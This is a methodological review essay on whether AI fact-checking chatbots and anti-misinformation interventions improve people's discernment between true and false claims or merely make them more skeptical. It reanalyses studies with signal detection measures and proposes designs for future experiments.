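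With so few true items, the score can't separate discernment from skepticism. Suppose a participant becomes slightly more doubtful of everything, so that every T falls by s and every K rises by s. The scores for false items rise by s and those for true items fall by s, and the average changes by

s × (false items − true items) / (all items)

A general shift of s points toward doubt produces no change if three items are true and three are false, and a change of s if all six are false. With six false items, a shift of 0.06 points would therefore reproduce the chatbot's entire effect. With five false items and one true one, a shift of 0.09 points would be enough.

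Using two ratings per item doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't correct for people who consistently rate items as fake. It does help with people who give high ratings to any question, since a 5 for "truthful" and a 5 for "fake" average out to a neutral score.

The researchers also told the three treatment groups, but not the control group, that they had seen "many true and false news" items. That reminder alone could have made people more suspicious. The other two treatment groups received it too, so it can't explain why the chatbot group scored higher than they did, but that difference wasn't reliable.

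### One week later

Relative to the control group, the chatbot group's score fell by 0.100 points over the following week (p = .090), while the scores of the written fact check group (−0.014) and the links group (+0.017) barely changed. Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's advantage reversed, and that in India the conversation may have harmed people's judgement of claims it didn't cover.

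The chatbot group had started 0.062 points ahead of the control group, so losing that lead would produce a relative fall of 0.062 even if the chatbot had left people no worse off. The last column of the next table adds the immediate gain to the later change. This total is approximate because only some of the participants came back.

| Country | Immediate gain over control | Change over the next week, relative to control | Approximate position after a week |
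|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.055 | −0.007 (p = .94) | +0.05 |
| India | +0.054 | −0.163 (p = .075) | −0.11 |
| Singapore | +0.069 | −0.145 (p = .24) | −0.08 |
| All three | +0.062 | −0.100 (p = .090) | −0.04 |

Overall, the chatbot group ended about 0.04 points below the control group. The later change has a standard error of 0.06, so this gap could easily be due to chance. So could the gap in India, which is 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.09.

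Fading gains also explain why the decline in India was about as large for claims the chatbot had never discussed. The comparison started from a score that the chatbot had just raised. If people judged new claims a week later as they would have without the chatbot, their score would fall relative to the control group's, which nothing had raised. The decline therefore shows that the gains did not transfer to new claims, but it does not show that the chatbot harmed people's judgment.

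One Indian result is harder to dismiss. When the researchers used only the last false item from the original session as the starting point, the relative fall was 0.528 points (p = .0008). This could still reflect the loss of a large gain, because the other two treatment groups also fell by about a quarter of a point on this measure, though not significantly. The Indian sample sizes are also inconsistent. The immediate comparison lists 446 people in the chatbot group and 443 in the control group, but the researchers report assigning only 384 and 397.

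One result in the American data is more encouraging. When an item from the original session appeared again a week later, the scores of all three treatment groups had risen by about half a point relative to the control group's. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to having seen the item before, but the control group had seen it too, so that effect should cancel out. More likely, people remembered the correction, however they had received it. In Singapore, however, the chatbot group did worse on repeated items, in a comparison of only 51 people with 62. These subgroups are too small to settle the question.

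Dependence is unlikely to explain any of this, because participants used the chatbot in only one session. Ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain it. If the original gain was a small rise in skepticism, people may have lost that skepticism over the week rather than discernment.

### Does asking teach more than telling?

Valdemar Danry, who led the month-long study with Rani, told MIT News that chatbots that give direct answers are more likely to make people rely on them, while those that ask questions are better at helping people learn to find the truth on their own. He based this on correlations between the chatbot's conversational style and participants' accuracy on fake items.

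| What the chatbot did | Correlation with aided accuracy | Correlation with later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Probed further over several messages | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Asked about flaws in the picture | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Asked what the user already knew | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Asked how confident the user was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Argued the opposite side | −0.56 | −0.24 |

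The top two rows suggest that questions slow people down at first but help them later. These correlations are poor evidence for that pattern, though it may be real and teachers would recognise it. The percentages Rani and colleagues report imply that each correlation rests on only about 48 data points. Guiding questions were present in 40 of them, which leaves only eight for comparison. A 95% interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from about 0.01 to 0.53. The researchers also examined at least ten other styles, so one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

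Asking people how confident they were had the most negative correlation with unaided accuracy, so the table also doesn't show that questions in general go with higher accuracy. It isn't clear what this category captured. The example dialogues all began with a request for a confidence rating, but the AI model that labelled the conversations found such requests in fewer than half of them.

The researchers also didn't randomly assign conversational styles. The chatbot adapted to what people wrote, so it may have asked thoughtful participants more guiding questions, and they may then have done better on the test for reasons unrelated to those questions. The paper's strongest correlation is between a conversational style and accuracy *before* the dialogue, which the dialogue can't have caused.

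The experiment by Jaidka and colleagues is a better test in one respect, because they randomly assigned people to a questioning chatbot or a written fact check. They found no sign that questioning had a larger effect after a week. The chatbot group's score fell by 0.086 points relative to the fact-check group's, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and it has the same ambiguity as every other result on this scale.

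But many participants hardly engaged with the chatbot's questions. When asked what the Amish photograph showed, one American replied, "I believe that was a good topic." An Indian participant, asked why a photograph might match its caption, wrote "Yeah right". Others complained about slow replies and repetition. Asking questions can only help if people try to answer them, and this chatbot gave the original caption and moved on whether or not they tried.

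The best evidence for holding back answers comes from mathematics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites an experiment in which high-school students who practised with GPT-4 did worse on their own afterwards. A version that guided students toward the answer reduced this harm but did not eliminate it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse once they no longer had it, though this may be because weaker solvers were the ones who asked. The paper recommends having people attempt a problem first, then giving them partial hints.

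Jaidka and colleagues propose something similar for news. Their chatbot would demonstrate the whole checking procedure once, then leave out more steps with each new claim, so users have to supply them. Neither their experiment nor the month-long study tested this.

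## Whether lessons and labels make people doubt true claims too

Rani et al. and Jaidka et al. hoped that discussing particular claims with a chatbot would teach people a general skill. Other researchers have tried to teach the skill directly, by showing people how misinformation works before they see any claims. News reports similarly warn that AI can produce realistic pictures of events that never happened. These lessons and warnings aren't about any particular claim, so they could easily make people doubt true claims as much as false ones.

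### Games that teach manipulation

The dispute over whether such lessons improve discernment began with two browser games, Go Viral! and Bad News. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player creates fake news and gathers followers using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and covers three techniques common in COVID-19 misinformation. Psychologists call this approach inoculation or prebunking, because players encounter a weakened form of manipulation in the hope that they will later resist real manipulation.

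In the early experiments, players rated false posts as less reliable after a game than before it, and the researchers concluded that the games help people spot misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers. They included ratings of true posts, which some of the original researchers had collected but left out of their main analysis. They measured discrimination with the AUC and response bias with an index called B″D:

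B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

Here (1 − H)(1 − F) is the chance that a person rejects both a randomly chosen true item and a randomly chosen false one, and HF is the chance that they accept both. The index runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything.

Eight groups in the reanalysis played one of the games, and five comparison groups played Tetris or did nothing. The table shows how much each measure rose after the first test, in standard deviations.

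| Measure | Rise after a game | Rise in comparison groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .61) |
| Skepticism (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .012) |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more skeptical without making them more discerning. The evidence for increased skepticism is stronger than the evidence that discernment doesn't improve. Their test statistic implies a 95% interval for the AUC difference from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a useful gain is possible. In all but one of the experiments, participants rated only two or three true items, which makes each person's AUC very noisy.

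The skepticism effect may also be smaller than 0.41. For some experiments, the researchers converted a test of differences among three to five sessions into the same units as a before-and-after change, which can inflate the effect. In simple averages of the direct before-and-after changes, the games' advantage over the comparison groups was about 0.24 for skepticism and 0.12 for discrimination.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test with more true items. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated one of the original experiments, using 8 true and 24 false tweets, with 353 student participants in total. After Bad News, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. The AUC was about the same for students who had played Bad News and those who had played Tetris,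 and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about eight to one. One team found a larger fall for false tweets than for true ones, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = .04).

### Why a later analysis found the opposite

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more skeptical or credulous overall.

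This may be partly because they had more data, which would let them detect a gain too small for the earlier analysis to find. They also included videos, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not. But Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling more of them doesn't remove it.

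The choice of test items can produce either result. In the largest experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, 13,564 players rated two true items and three false ones. The true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players already rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game. The false items were obscure inventions, such as a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, and averaged 2.6. After the game, the AUC rose from 88% to 91%. But people who remember months of news about Brexit will keep believing the Brexit item however suspicious they become, so a general rise in skepticism would show up mainly in the false items and look like better discrimination.

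Another experiment used true items about as obscure as the false ones, such as a report that the Super Bowl's television ratings had hit a ten-year low. In that experiment, playing Bad News made people more skeptical but hardly changed the AUC (73% before, 75% after).

Recognising manipulation is also a different skill from recognising falsehood. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024). They used headlines based on existing true and false stories, and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved only when the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy.

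A simple model shows why the items matter so much. Suppose a lesson makes every claim that uses a taught technique seem m standard deviations less plausible. Let u be the share of false claims that use the technique, and t the share of true claims that do. If the person's cut-off stays where it was, then approximately

change in d′ = m(u − t)

change in c = m(u + t)/2

The next table applies this to a person with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, with m set at half a standard deviation.

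| Who uses the technique | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% of false claims, 10% of true ones | 67% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% of each | 60% | 23% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 90% of each | 52% | 17% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The same lesson helps people tell true claims from false ones in the second row but only makes them more skeptical in the last two, even though belief in false claims falls to 17% in both the second and fourth rows.

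In most of the game experiments, the researchers wrote the false items to illustrate the techniques the games teach and took the true ones from real news events. This makes u high and probably keeps t low. Simchon and colleagues could therefore be right that inoculation improves discrimination on such items, even if people who apply the same lesson to ordinary news gain much less. Their gain depends on how often the true claims they meet use the same techniques.

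The model predicts at least a small rise in skepticism, so it doesn't explain why Simchon and colleagues found none. Perhaps players also became a little more trusting of claims that didn't use the techniques. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* outlines a meta-analysis that would estimate d′ and c from individual participants' data across many kinds of intervention, which could help settle the question.

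### Fact checks, tips and warnings about AI

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common interventions, including fact checks and media-literacy tips, lowered belief in true information as well as false.

This seems to conflict with DeVerna and colleagues' finding that human fact checks raised belief in true headlines. Belief probably rose because participants saw a fact check under every headline, so half of the fact checks confirmed that a headline was true. Fact-checkers usually publish few confirmations, and people who see mostly debunkings have little reason to become more confident in any claim.

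Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning about AI on 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to invent a news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools (a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes). A third group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four real and four made with AI, and judged whether each event had happened.

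| Group | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Art video | about 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | 0.22 |

(Tulin and colleagues give c the opposite sign, so the table reverses it. They also print a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but their interval of 0.03 to 0.38 implies a value of about 0.2.)

Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. The evidence for more skepticism comes from a separate analysis of individual answers, in which the disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16%, or from roughly 52% of items to 56%. The effect was similar for real and AI-made news. But this analysis seems to treat about 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The published intervals for c imply a difference of 0.15 between the disinformation video and no video, with a 95%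 interval from about 0 to 0.3. The video probably made people slightly more skeptical, but the evidence is borderline.

The video gave no advice on spotting fakes, so there was little reason to expect better discrimination. Many viewers said it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The stories were also very hard to judge. Participants' average d′ was only 0.15, so even people who had seen no video could barely tell the real ones from the invented ones.

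Labels can have a similar effect on the headlines they are attached to. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people believed headlines less when a label said that AI had generated them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. In the model above, a label that appears equally often on true and false headlines has u equal to t, so it lowers belief in both without improving discrimination. Such a label would help readers judge truth only if AI-generated headlines were false more often than others. That could be true on some websites, but a news organisation that uses AI to draft accurate headlines would lose credibility for disclosing it.

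### A briefing with a reminder

Guo and colleagues' briefing on persuasion tactics raised the AUC from 76% to 80%. They tried to avoid general skepticism by adding a short reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false.

To prepare the briefing, they had GPT-4o identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims true, so these percentages mostly estimate u, the share of false claims that use a strategy, and give little information about t, the share of true claims that do. Accurate reporting also cites authorities, so a strategy can be very common in misinformation and still be a poor sign of it.

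In July 2026, Guo and colleagues tested the briefing on 749 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read nothing, a question about accuracy, the reminder alone, the strategies alone, or both (the full briefing). People who read the strategies also practised identifying them in three claims. Everyone then rated how believable 20 new claims were, from 1 to 7. The seven true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o wrote the 13 false ones.

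| Outcome | Full briefing compared with none | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims | almost no change | within the preset bound |
| Belief in false claims | −0.23 | −0.45 to −0.01 |
| Difference score, all claims | +0.23 | p = .39 |
| Difference score, unfamiliar claims | +0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| Difference score, familiar claims | +0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |
| AUC | +4 percentage points | p = .047 |

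The result for true claims is encouraging. Before the experiment, Guo and colleagues had decided to treat any difference under 0.3 standard deviations as negligible, and every group met that standard. The five averages all lay between 5.08 and 5.09. (With about 150 people per group, they would normally differ by a tenth of a point or so, so their closeness is partly luck.)

The bound was fairly loose, however. The data can't rule out a fall in belief of about 0.2 standard deviations, while the average gain in the difference score was only 0.15. A small rise in skepticism could have gone unnoticed, though a large one is unlikely.

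The evidence of better discernment is weaker, because only the AUC, a secondary measure, rose significantly across all claims. If that rise is real, it corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2, a worthwhile gain from a single briefing. Guo and colleagues planned the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar claims in advance, and the briefings' effects depended significantly on familiarity (p = .0004). But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which may have affected what seemed familiar.

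More people also dropped out of the groups that received the strategies (15% against 8%), mostly while reading the briefing, so those who stayed may have been more motivated. It also isn't clear how much participants used what they had learned. After the full briefing, only 4.1% of their written explanations for rating false claims mentioned a taught strategy, though this was three times as often as without a briefing. People may also use a strategy without writing it down.

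The result is also limited because GPT-4o wrote the false claims. Participants may have been telling its prose apart from that of journalists and officials, and the strategies could have helped them do this even if they don't help people tell true claims from false ones in general. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to AI-generated misinformation.

People who learned the strategies kept believing true claims with or without the reminder, with no detectable difference between the two groups, but the reminder made a large difference to one language model. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each model rate claims in the role of 50 simulated Americans. The claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. To compare the models, the researchers used only false claims about which the model reported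 having no reliable knowledge.

| Briefing given to Gemini 2.5 Flash | True claims | False claims | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Strategies alone | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Strategies with the reminder | not stated | not stated | 1.96 |

With the strategies alone, Gemini rated true claims lower and false claims the same. This is worse than general skepticism, which would have lowered both. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had without any briefing. The three briefings ranked in the same order by AUC, so the strategies alone did make Gemini worse at separating true claims from false ones.

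GPT-4o-mini's improvement depended much less on the reminder. Across all the claims, the strategies alone raised its AUC from 68% to 82%, and with the reminder added it was 81%. The reminder raised its difference score from 1.61 to 2.06, but since the AUC didn't improve, that increase probably reflects a change in how the model used the rating scale.

The Gemini results come from one model and one set of instructions. Using 50 simulated people doesn't make the results much more general, because all 50 are the same model answering in different roles.

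### From warnings to verdicts

An assistant that checks a claim usually gives a verdict, which can raise belief in one claim and lower it in the next. A general warning can only make someone more or less suspicious, so the experiments with games, tips and warnings can't show how an accurate assistant would change its users' response bias. The human fact checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment also gave verdicts, and they made people slightly less skeptical.

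The Gemini result is the most directly relevant to assistants because it concerns the assistant's own judgement. A developer might reasonably tell an assistant to watch for manipulative language. If the assistant then treated such language as evidence of falsehood, it would call fewer true claims true, and users would adopt some of those errors, as they did when ChatGPT called true headlines false. People who read a lesson about manipulation can set it aside for a claim they know to be true, but people who see only the assistant's verdict may not realise that the claim's wording influenced it.

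Assistants give general advice along with their verdicts. Routine advice may have little effect. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, participants who saw GPT-3.5's reminders to check credible sources had about the same response bias (c) as people who saw no fact checks. A long argument can have more effect. Costello and colleagues' debunking chatbots also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered.

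People might doubt an assistant's news summaries if they know AI wrote them, as they did with headlines in Altay and Gilardi's research. But knowing that AI was involved doesn't seem to stop fact checks from working, since Chae and Tewksbury found that fact checks labelled as AI-assisted still improved discernment.

Repeated use of an assistant could make any skepticism last longer. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, 58 people played Bad News and rated the same posts again immediately and after 1, 5 and 13 weeks. They remained more skeptical throughout. In another, 54 people took a second test straight after the game and no further test until nine weeks later, when the increase in skepticism was no longer significant. Someone who asks an assistant about dubious claims every day gets frequent reminders that claims can be false. But Rani and colleagues'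 participants became more credulous over their month with a chatbot, which, whatever the cause, doesn't support the fear that regular use causes general doubt.

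## What a study needs in order to tell the answers apart

An AI assistant could make its users better at telling true claims from false ones, more skeptical, more credulous, or just deferential to the assistant. The next table shows what researchers should find in each case if they compare users with similar people who have no assistant. The columns for belief, d′ and c describe judgements users make with the assistant's help.

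| Effect on users | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c | New claims judged without help | Claims the assistant gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better discernment | More | Fewer | Rises | Unchanged | d′ still higher | Users often reject the wrong answer |
| Skepticism | Fewer | Fewer | Unchanged | Rises | c still higher, if the habit lasts | Less belief, whatever the assistant answered |
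| Credulity toward claims | More | More | Unchanged | Falls | c still lower, if the habit lasts | More belief, whatever the assistant answered |
| Deference to an accurate assistant | More | Fewer | Rises toward the assistant's | Moves toward the assistant's | Same as without an assistant | Users adopt the error |

Only the last two columns separate better discernment from deference to an accurate assistant. The assistant's wrong answers also distinguish a skeptic from a user who defers to a very cautious assistant. Both are less likely to believe claims in general, but if the assistant endorses a false claim, only the deferential user believes it more.

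Real users will probably show a mixture, so a study should estimate the size of each effect instead of picking one row.

### Choosing the claims

A study needs more than a handful of true and false claims. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true news items and two false ones. Participants believed 47% of the true items and 21% of the false ones on average, which implies a d′ of about 0.74, but the study reports 0.33. The usual correction for perfect scores probably explains the difference. With only two false items, it changes a false-alarm rate of 0 to 25%, so participants who believed neither false item lost most of their advantage.

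True and false claims should also be equally familiar. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgements of headlines by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. The average d′ was 1.19. In the six experiments that asked about familiarity, people's threshold for believing a headline was about 1.03 lower if it was familiar. If 70% of a study's true claims and 30% of its false ones were familiar, someone with this bias who couldn't otherwise tell true from false would have a d′ of about 0.4.

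Researchers can ask a separate group to rate the claims beforehand, then choose sets that match. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* compared its news items for readability and familiarity. Claims should also match in date, because an assistant may know less about recent events. Sultan and colleagues found that d′ was 0.44 higher when participants saw where a headline came from, so researchers should show the source for every claim or for none.

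A stricter method is to write a true and a false version of each claim, changing only a name or a figure, and show each participant one version at random. The two versions then share a topic, style and date. But altered facts may be duller than the falsehoods that spread online, so a study would also need some claims that people really shared.

Matching for difficulty means true claims should be about as hard to recognise as false ones, so people without help would have a c near 0. If their d′ is near 1, it has room to rise or fall.

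According to Sultan and colleagues, almost all experiments use equal numbers of true and false claims. Researchers could instead randomly assign participants to sets in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the claims are true. Users can learn the mix from the assistant's verdicts. Someone whose assistant has labeled fourteen of twenty claims false has good reason to expect more false claims and to raise their threshold for calling a claim true. If c rises only in the mostly false set, users have adapted to the mix. If it rises by the same amount in all three sets, the assistant has made them more skeptical in general.

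### Comparison groups

A group without AI should judge the same claims at the same times, after the same warning that some are false. Its results show how much judgements change because of practice, boredom, suspicion or a harder set of claims. Rani and colleagues had no such group.

A comparison group that uses a search engine for the same amount of time shows whether the assistant adds anything to what people could find for themselves. Without this group, researchers can't rule out that a gain came from having any source of information, or from thinking about each claim for a few more minutes.

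Researchers should recruit all the groups together, because groups recruited separately may differ in discernment from the start. Sultan and colleagues found that d′ was 0.6 higher among people recruited through MTurk than among those recruited through Lucid, another online platform. That gap is as large as the whole benefit of human fact checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers recruited the human fact-check group a year or more after the other groups.

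### Wrong answers assigned at random

To measure deference, researchers should randomize, for each participant, which claims the assistant gets wrong. DeVerna and colleagues used whatever errors GPT-3.5 made. The model never called a false headline true, so their experiment couldn't measure the effect of a wrong endorsement. It called four true headlines false, so anything unusual about those four also affects the estimate for wrong debunkings.

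Suppose each participant judges 20 true and 20 false claims with an assistant that classifies 80% of each kind correctly. For every participant, the assistant calls four true claims false and four false claims true, but which claims it gets wrong varies from person to person. Researchers can then measure advice discrimination by comparing, for each claim, people who saw the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer.

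The wrong answers should be ones that real assistants give, since people may more easily spot errors that researchers made up. Researchers could ask several models about each claim many times and keep the wrong answers.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on moral judgements, comes close to this design. The researchers varied whether an AI model's verdict was correct, what kind of error its reasoning contained and what tone it used. Participants then reported whether they had noticed an error, how far they agreed and how much they trusted the answer. But each person saw only one scenario, so the researchers couldn't compare how the same person responded to right and wrong verdicts.

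Seeding errors means deliberately misleading people. Researchers can reduce the harm by warning participants at the start, much as commercial chatbots do, that the assistant makes mistakes. They can also leave out claims that could hurt someone who believed them, such as those about drug doses or polling dates. They should also limit the number of falsehoods. Guo and colleagues tested 2,000 AI-written false claims only on language models, because they judged it inappropriate to show people so much deliberately persuasive false content.

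It also helps to put the seeded errors at the end of the study, after every other test, so that researchers can correct them within minutes and the debriefing can't affect any other result. Guo and colleagues ended their experiment by showing participants the verdict on every claim they had rated. But a verdict alone may not be enough after a persuasive conversation. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people who heard a case for a conspiracy theory and then a detailed rebuttal still believed it more than people who had heard only the case against it. Researchers should explain the evidence and then check that belief has returned to its starting level.

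### Testing people without the assistant

Participants should judge new claims without the assistant at least a week after using it. That way, they can't copy or remember an answer, and any critical mood from the first session has had time to fade. Including a few of the original claims would separately show how much participants remember.

People taking part at home might consult a chatbot during this test. A short time limit would make that harder, but it can also reduce discernment, as *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found, so every group needs the same limit. A supervised test would be better, though more expensive.

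Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer. Researchers can combine each answer with its rating into one scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true" and calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't rise just because an assistant makes people use the ends of the scale more. Rani and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 0 to 100%, but their main analysis used only whether each answer was right.

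A "not sure" option can distort the measurement of discernment. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people to judge whether they were dealing with an AI or a human, and left "not sure" answers out of the calculation of d′. If a study of truth discernment did the same, and an assistant led people to answer "not sure" about the hardest claims, d′ would rise without any gain in ability. A forced choice with a confidence rating avoids this problem.

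### One model for sensitivity and bias

Researchers can estimate the changes in d′ and c together with a probit regression:

P(judged true) = Φ(b0 + b1·truth + b2·AI + b3·truth×AI)

Here Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion, so it reverses z. Truth is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and AI is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for people without it. Without the assistant, the model gives

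z(H) = b0 + b1/2 and z(F) = b0 − b1/2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = b1, and multiplying their sum by −1/2 gives c = −b0. With the assistant, the same steps give d′ = b1 + b3 and c = −(b0 + b2). So b3 is the change in d′, and −b2 is the change in c.

A hypothetical user working alone believes 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. After copying half the verdicts of a very cautious assistant, the user believes 54.5% of true claims and 18% of false ones. The model gives b2 = −0.40, a large shift toward skepticism, and b3 = 0.03, almost no gain in sensitivity.

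If researchers coded true claims as 1 and false ones as 0, b2 would measure only the change in z(F), so it would be negative whenever users believed fewer false claims. Researchers could then mistake a pure gain in discernment for skepticism.

The model can also include a variable for the search group and another for claims that suit the participant's politics. The interaction between the political variable and AI shows whether the assistant changed myside bias.

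Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to fit such a model and why it needs random effects for both participants and items. A random effect lets each person or claim differ from the average by an amount that the model estimates. Because they study lie detection, they count "lie" as the positive answer, which reverses the sign of the criterion.

The model needs random effects for participants because some people are more trusting or more discerning than others, so forty answers from one person carry less information than forty answers from forty people. It also needs random effects for claims because the study's headlines are only a sample of those people might see. Without them, the conclusions apply only to the headlines tested. The model needs no separate correction for perfect scores, because it estimates each person's ability partly from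 everyone else's answers.

Treating answers as independent when they are not can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, which uses data simulated to resemble a real experiment, 106 people each judge 40 statements. The model estimates an average d′ of about 0, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If researchers treated the 4,240 answers as independent, the interval would extend only about 0.08 in each direction.

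An experiment with an assistant should also let the effect of AI vary from claim to claim. The assistant may give a decisive answer about one claim and a vague or wrong one about the next, so its average effect depends on which claims the researchers chose.

### How many people and how many claims

Rani and colleagues' study shows how imprecise a small test can be. In each test, 67 people judged two true and two false items, which makes 134 judgements of each kind. The standard error of z(H) is approximately

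√[H(1 − H)/n] / φ(z(H))

where n is the number of judgements and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With H at 69%, this comes to 0.040/0.352, or 0.113. If F is 31%, z(F) has the same standard error, so the standard error of d′ is √2 × 0.113, or about 0.16. For the difference between two tests, it is √2 × 0.16, or about 0.23. A change in d′ would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

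That calculation leaves out differences between people and between items. Stable differences between people should largely cancel because the same 67 people took every test, but differences between items would not. Suppose each session used eight true and eight false items, and items varied in plausibility by half a standard deviation. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.4, so a fall of 0.8 in d′, roughly what the published percentages suggest, would be borderline significant. Even with ten thousand participants, the standard error would remain above 0.3. Researchers could remove most of this uncertainty by rotating the items so that each appeared equally often in every session.

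A larger study might have 300 people in each group, each judging 20 true and 20 false claims. The next table gives the approximate standard error for the assistant's effect on d′, assuming that people's d′ varies by 0.5 around an average of 1 and that the assistant's effect varies by 0.3 from claim to claim.

| People per group | Claims in the study | Standard error of the change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
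| 300 | The same 20 true and 20 false for everyone | 0.11 |
| 600 | The same 20 true and 20 false for everyone | 0.10 |
| 300 | A random 20 of each, from 100 true and 100 false | 0.07 |

Doubling the number of participants hardly helps if they all judge the same claims. Drawing the claims from a larger pool helps much more and takes no extra time from participants. With the design in the bottom row, researchers would detect a gain of 0.2 in d′ more than four times out of five.

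### Showing that skepticism has not increased

Users may have become more skeptical even if the change in c isn't statistically significant, because a small study would often miss such a change. To show that any increase in skepticism is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then show that all plausible values for the increase are below that limit.

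An increase of 0.1 in c might be a reasonable limit. For someone with a d′ of 1 and no initial bias, it would lower belief in both true and false claims by about 3.5 percentage points. If people's c varies by 0.4, the design with 300 people per group and 200 claims gives the change in c a standard error of about 0.04. Even if the assistant had no effect on c, researchers could rule out an increase of 0.1 only about three-quarters of the time. Doing so nine times in ten would take roughly 560 people per group.

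Zloteanu and Vuorre describe a similar rule for changes in either direction, under which an effect counts as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lies inside a range set beforehand. Luettgau and colleagues applied this rule backwards. They cited an interval that "fully encloses" the negligible range as support for their null result, but any estimate near zero has such an interval if it is imprecise enough.

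Researchers also have to define "no added skepticism". Guo and colleagues tested whether belief in true claims stayed about the same, but that can happen even when c rises. Since z(H) = d′/2 − c, a rise of 0.2 in d′ offsets a rise of 0.1 in c. In this example, people demand more plausibility before they believe a claim, yet belief in true claims stays at 69% while belief in false ones falls from 31% to 24%. A study can report both measures. Someone worried about the harm from skepticism should probably test belief in true claims, while someone who wants to know how the assistant works should test c.

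### Unequal curves and half-true claims

The probit model assumes that true and false claims vary equally in plausibility. If true claims vary more, perhaps because some are common knowledge and others are startling, skepticism can look like better discernment. For example, the average true claim might be one unit more plausible than the average false one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for true claims and 1 for false ones.

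| Cut-off, in units above the average false claim | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 31% | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 7% | 1.2 |

Only the cut-off differs between the two rows, yet d′ rises by a third of a unit. The AUC calculated from the underlying curves is 71% in both. Confidence ratings solve this problem because each step on the scale acts as a separate cut-off, so researchers can estimate how widely each curve spreads.

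Many claims are neither true nor false. Of the fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues analysed, 19.4% had verdicts such as "half true" or "missing context". H and F aren't defined for these claims, and counting them as true or false would penalise people who judged them sensibly. Researchers could analyse them separately by asking users how likely each claim is to be accurate and comparing their answers with those of several fact-checkers. A good assistant should move users toward the middle of the scale on such claims, whereas a skeptical user would rate them close to false.

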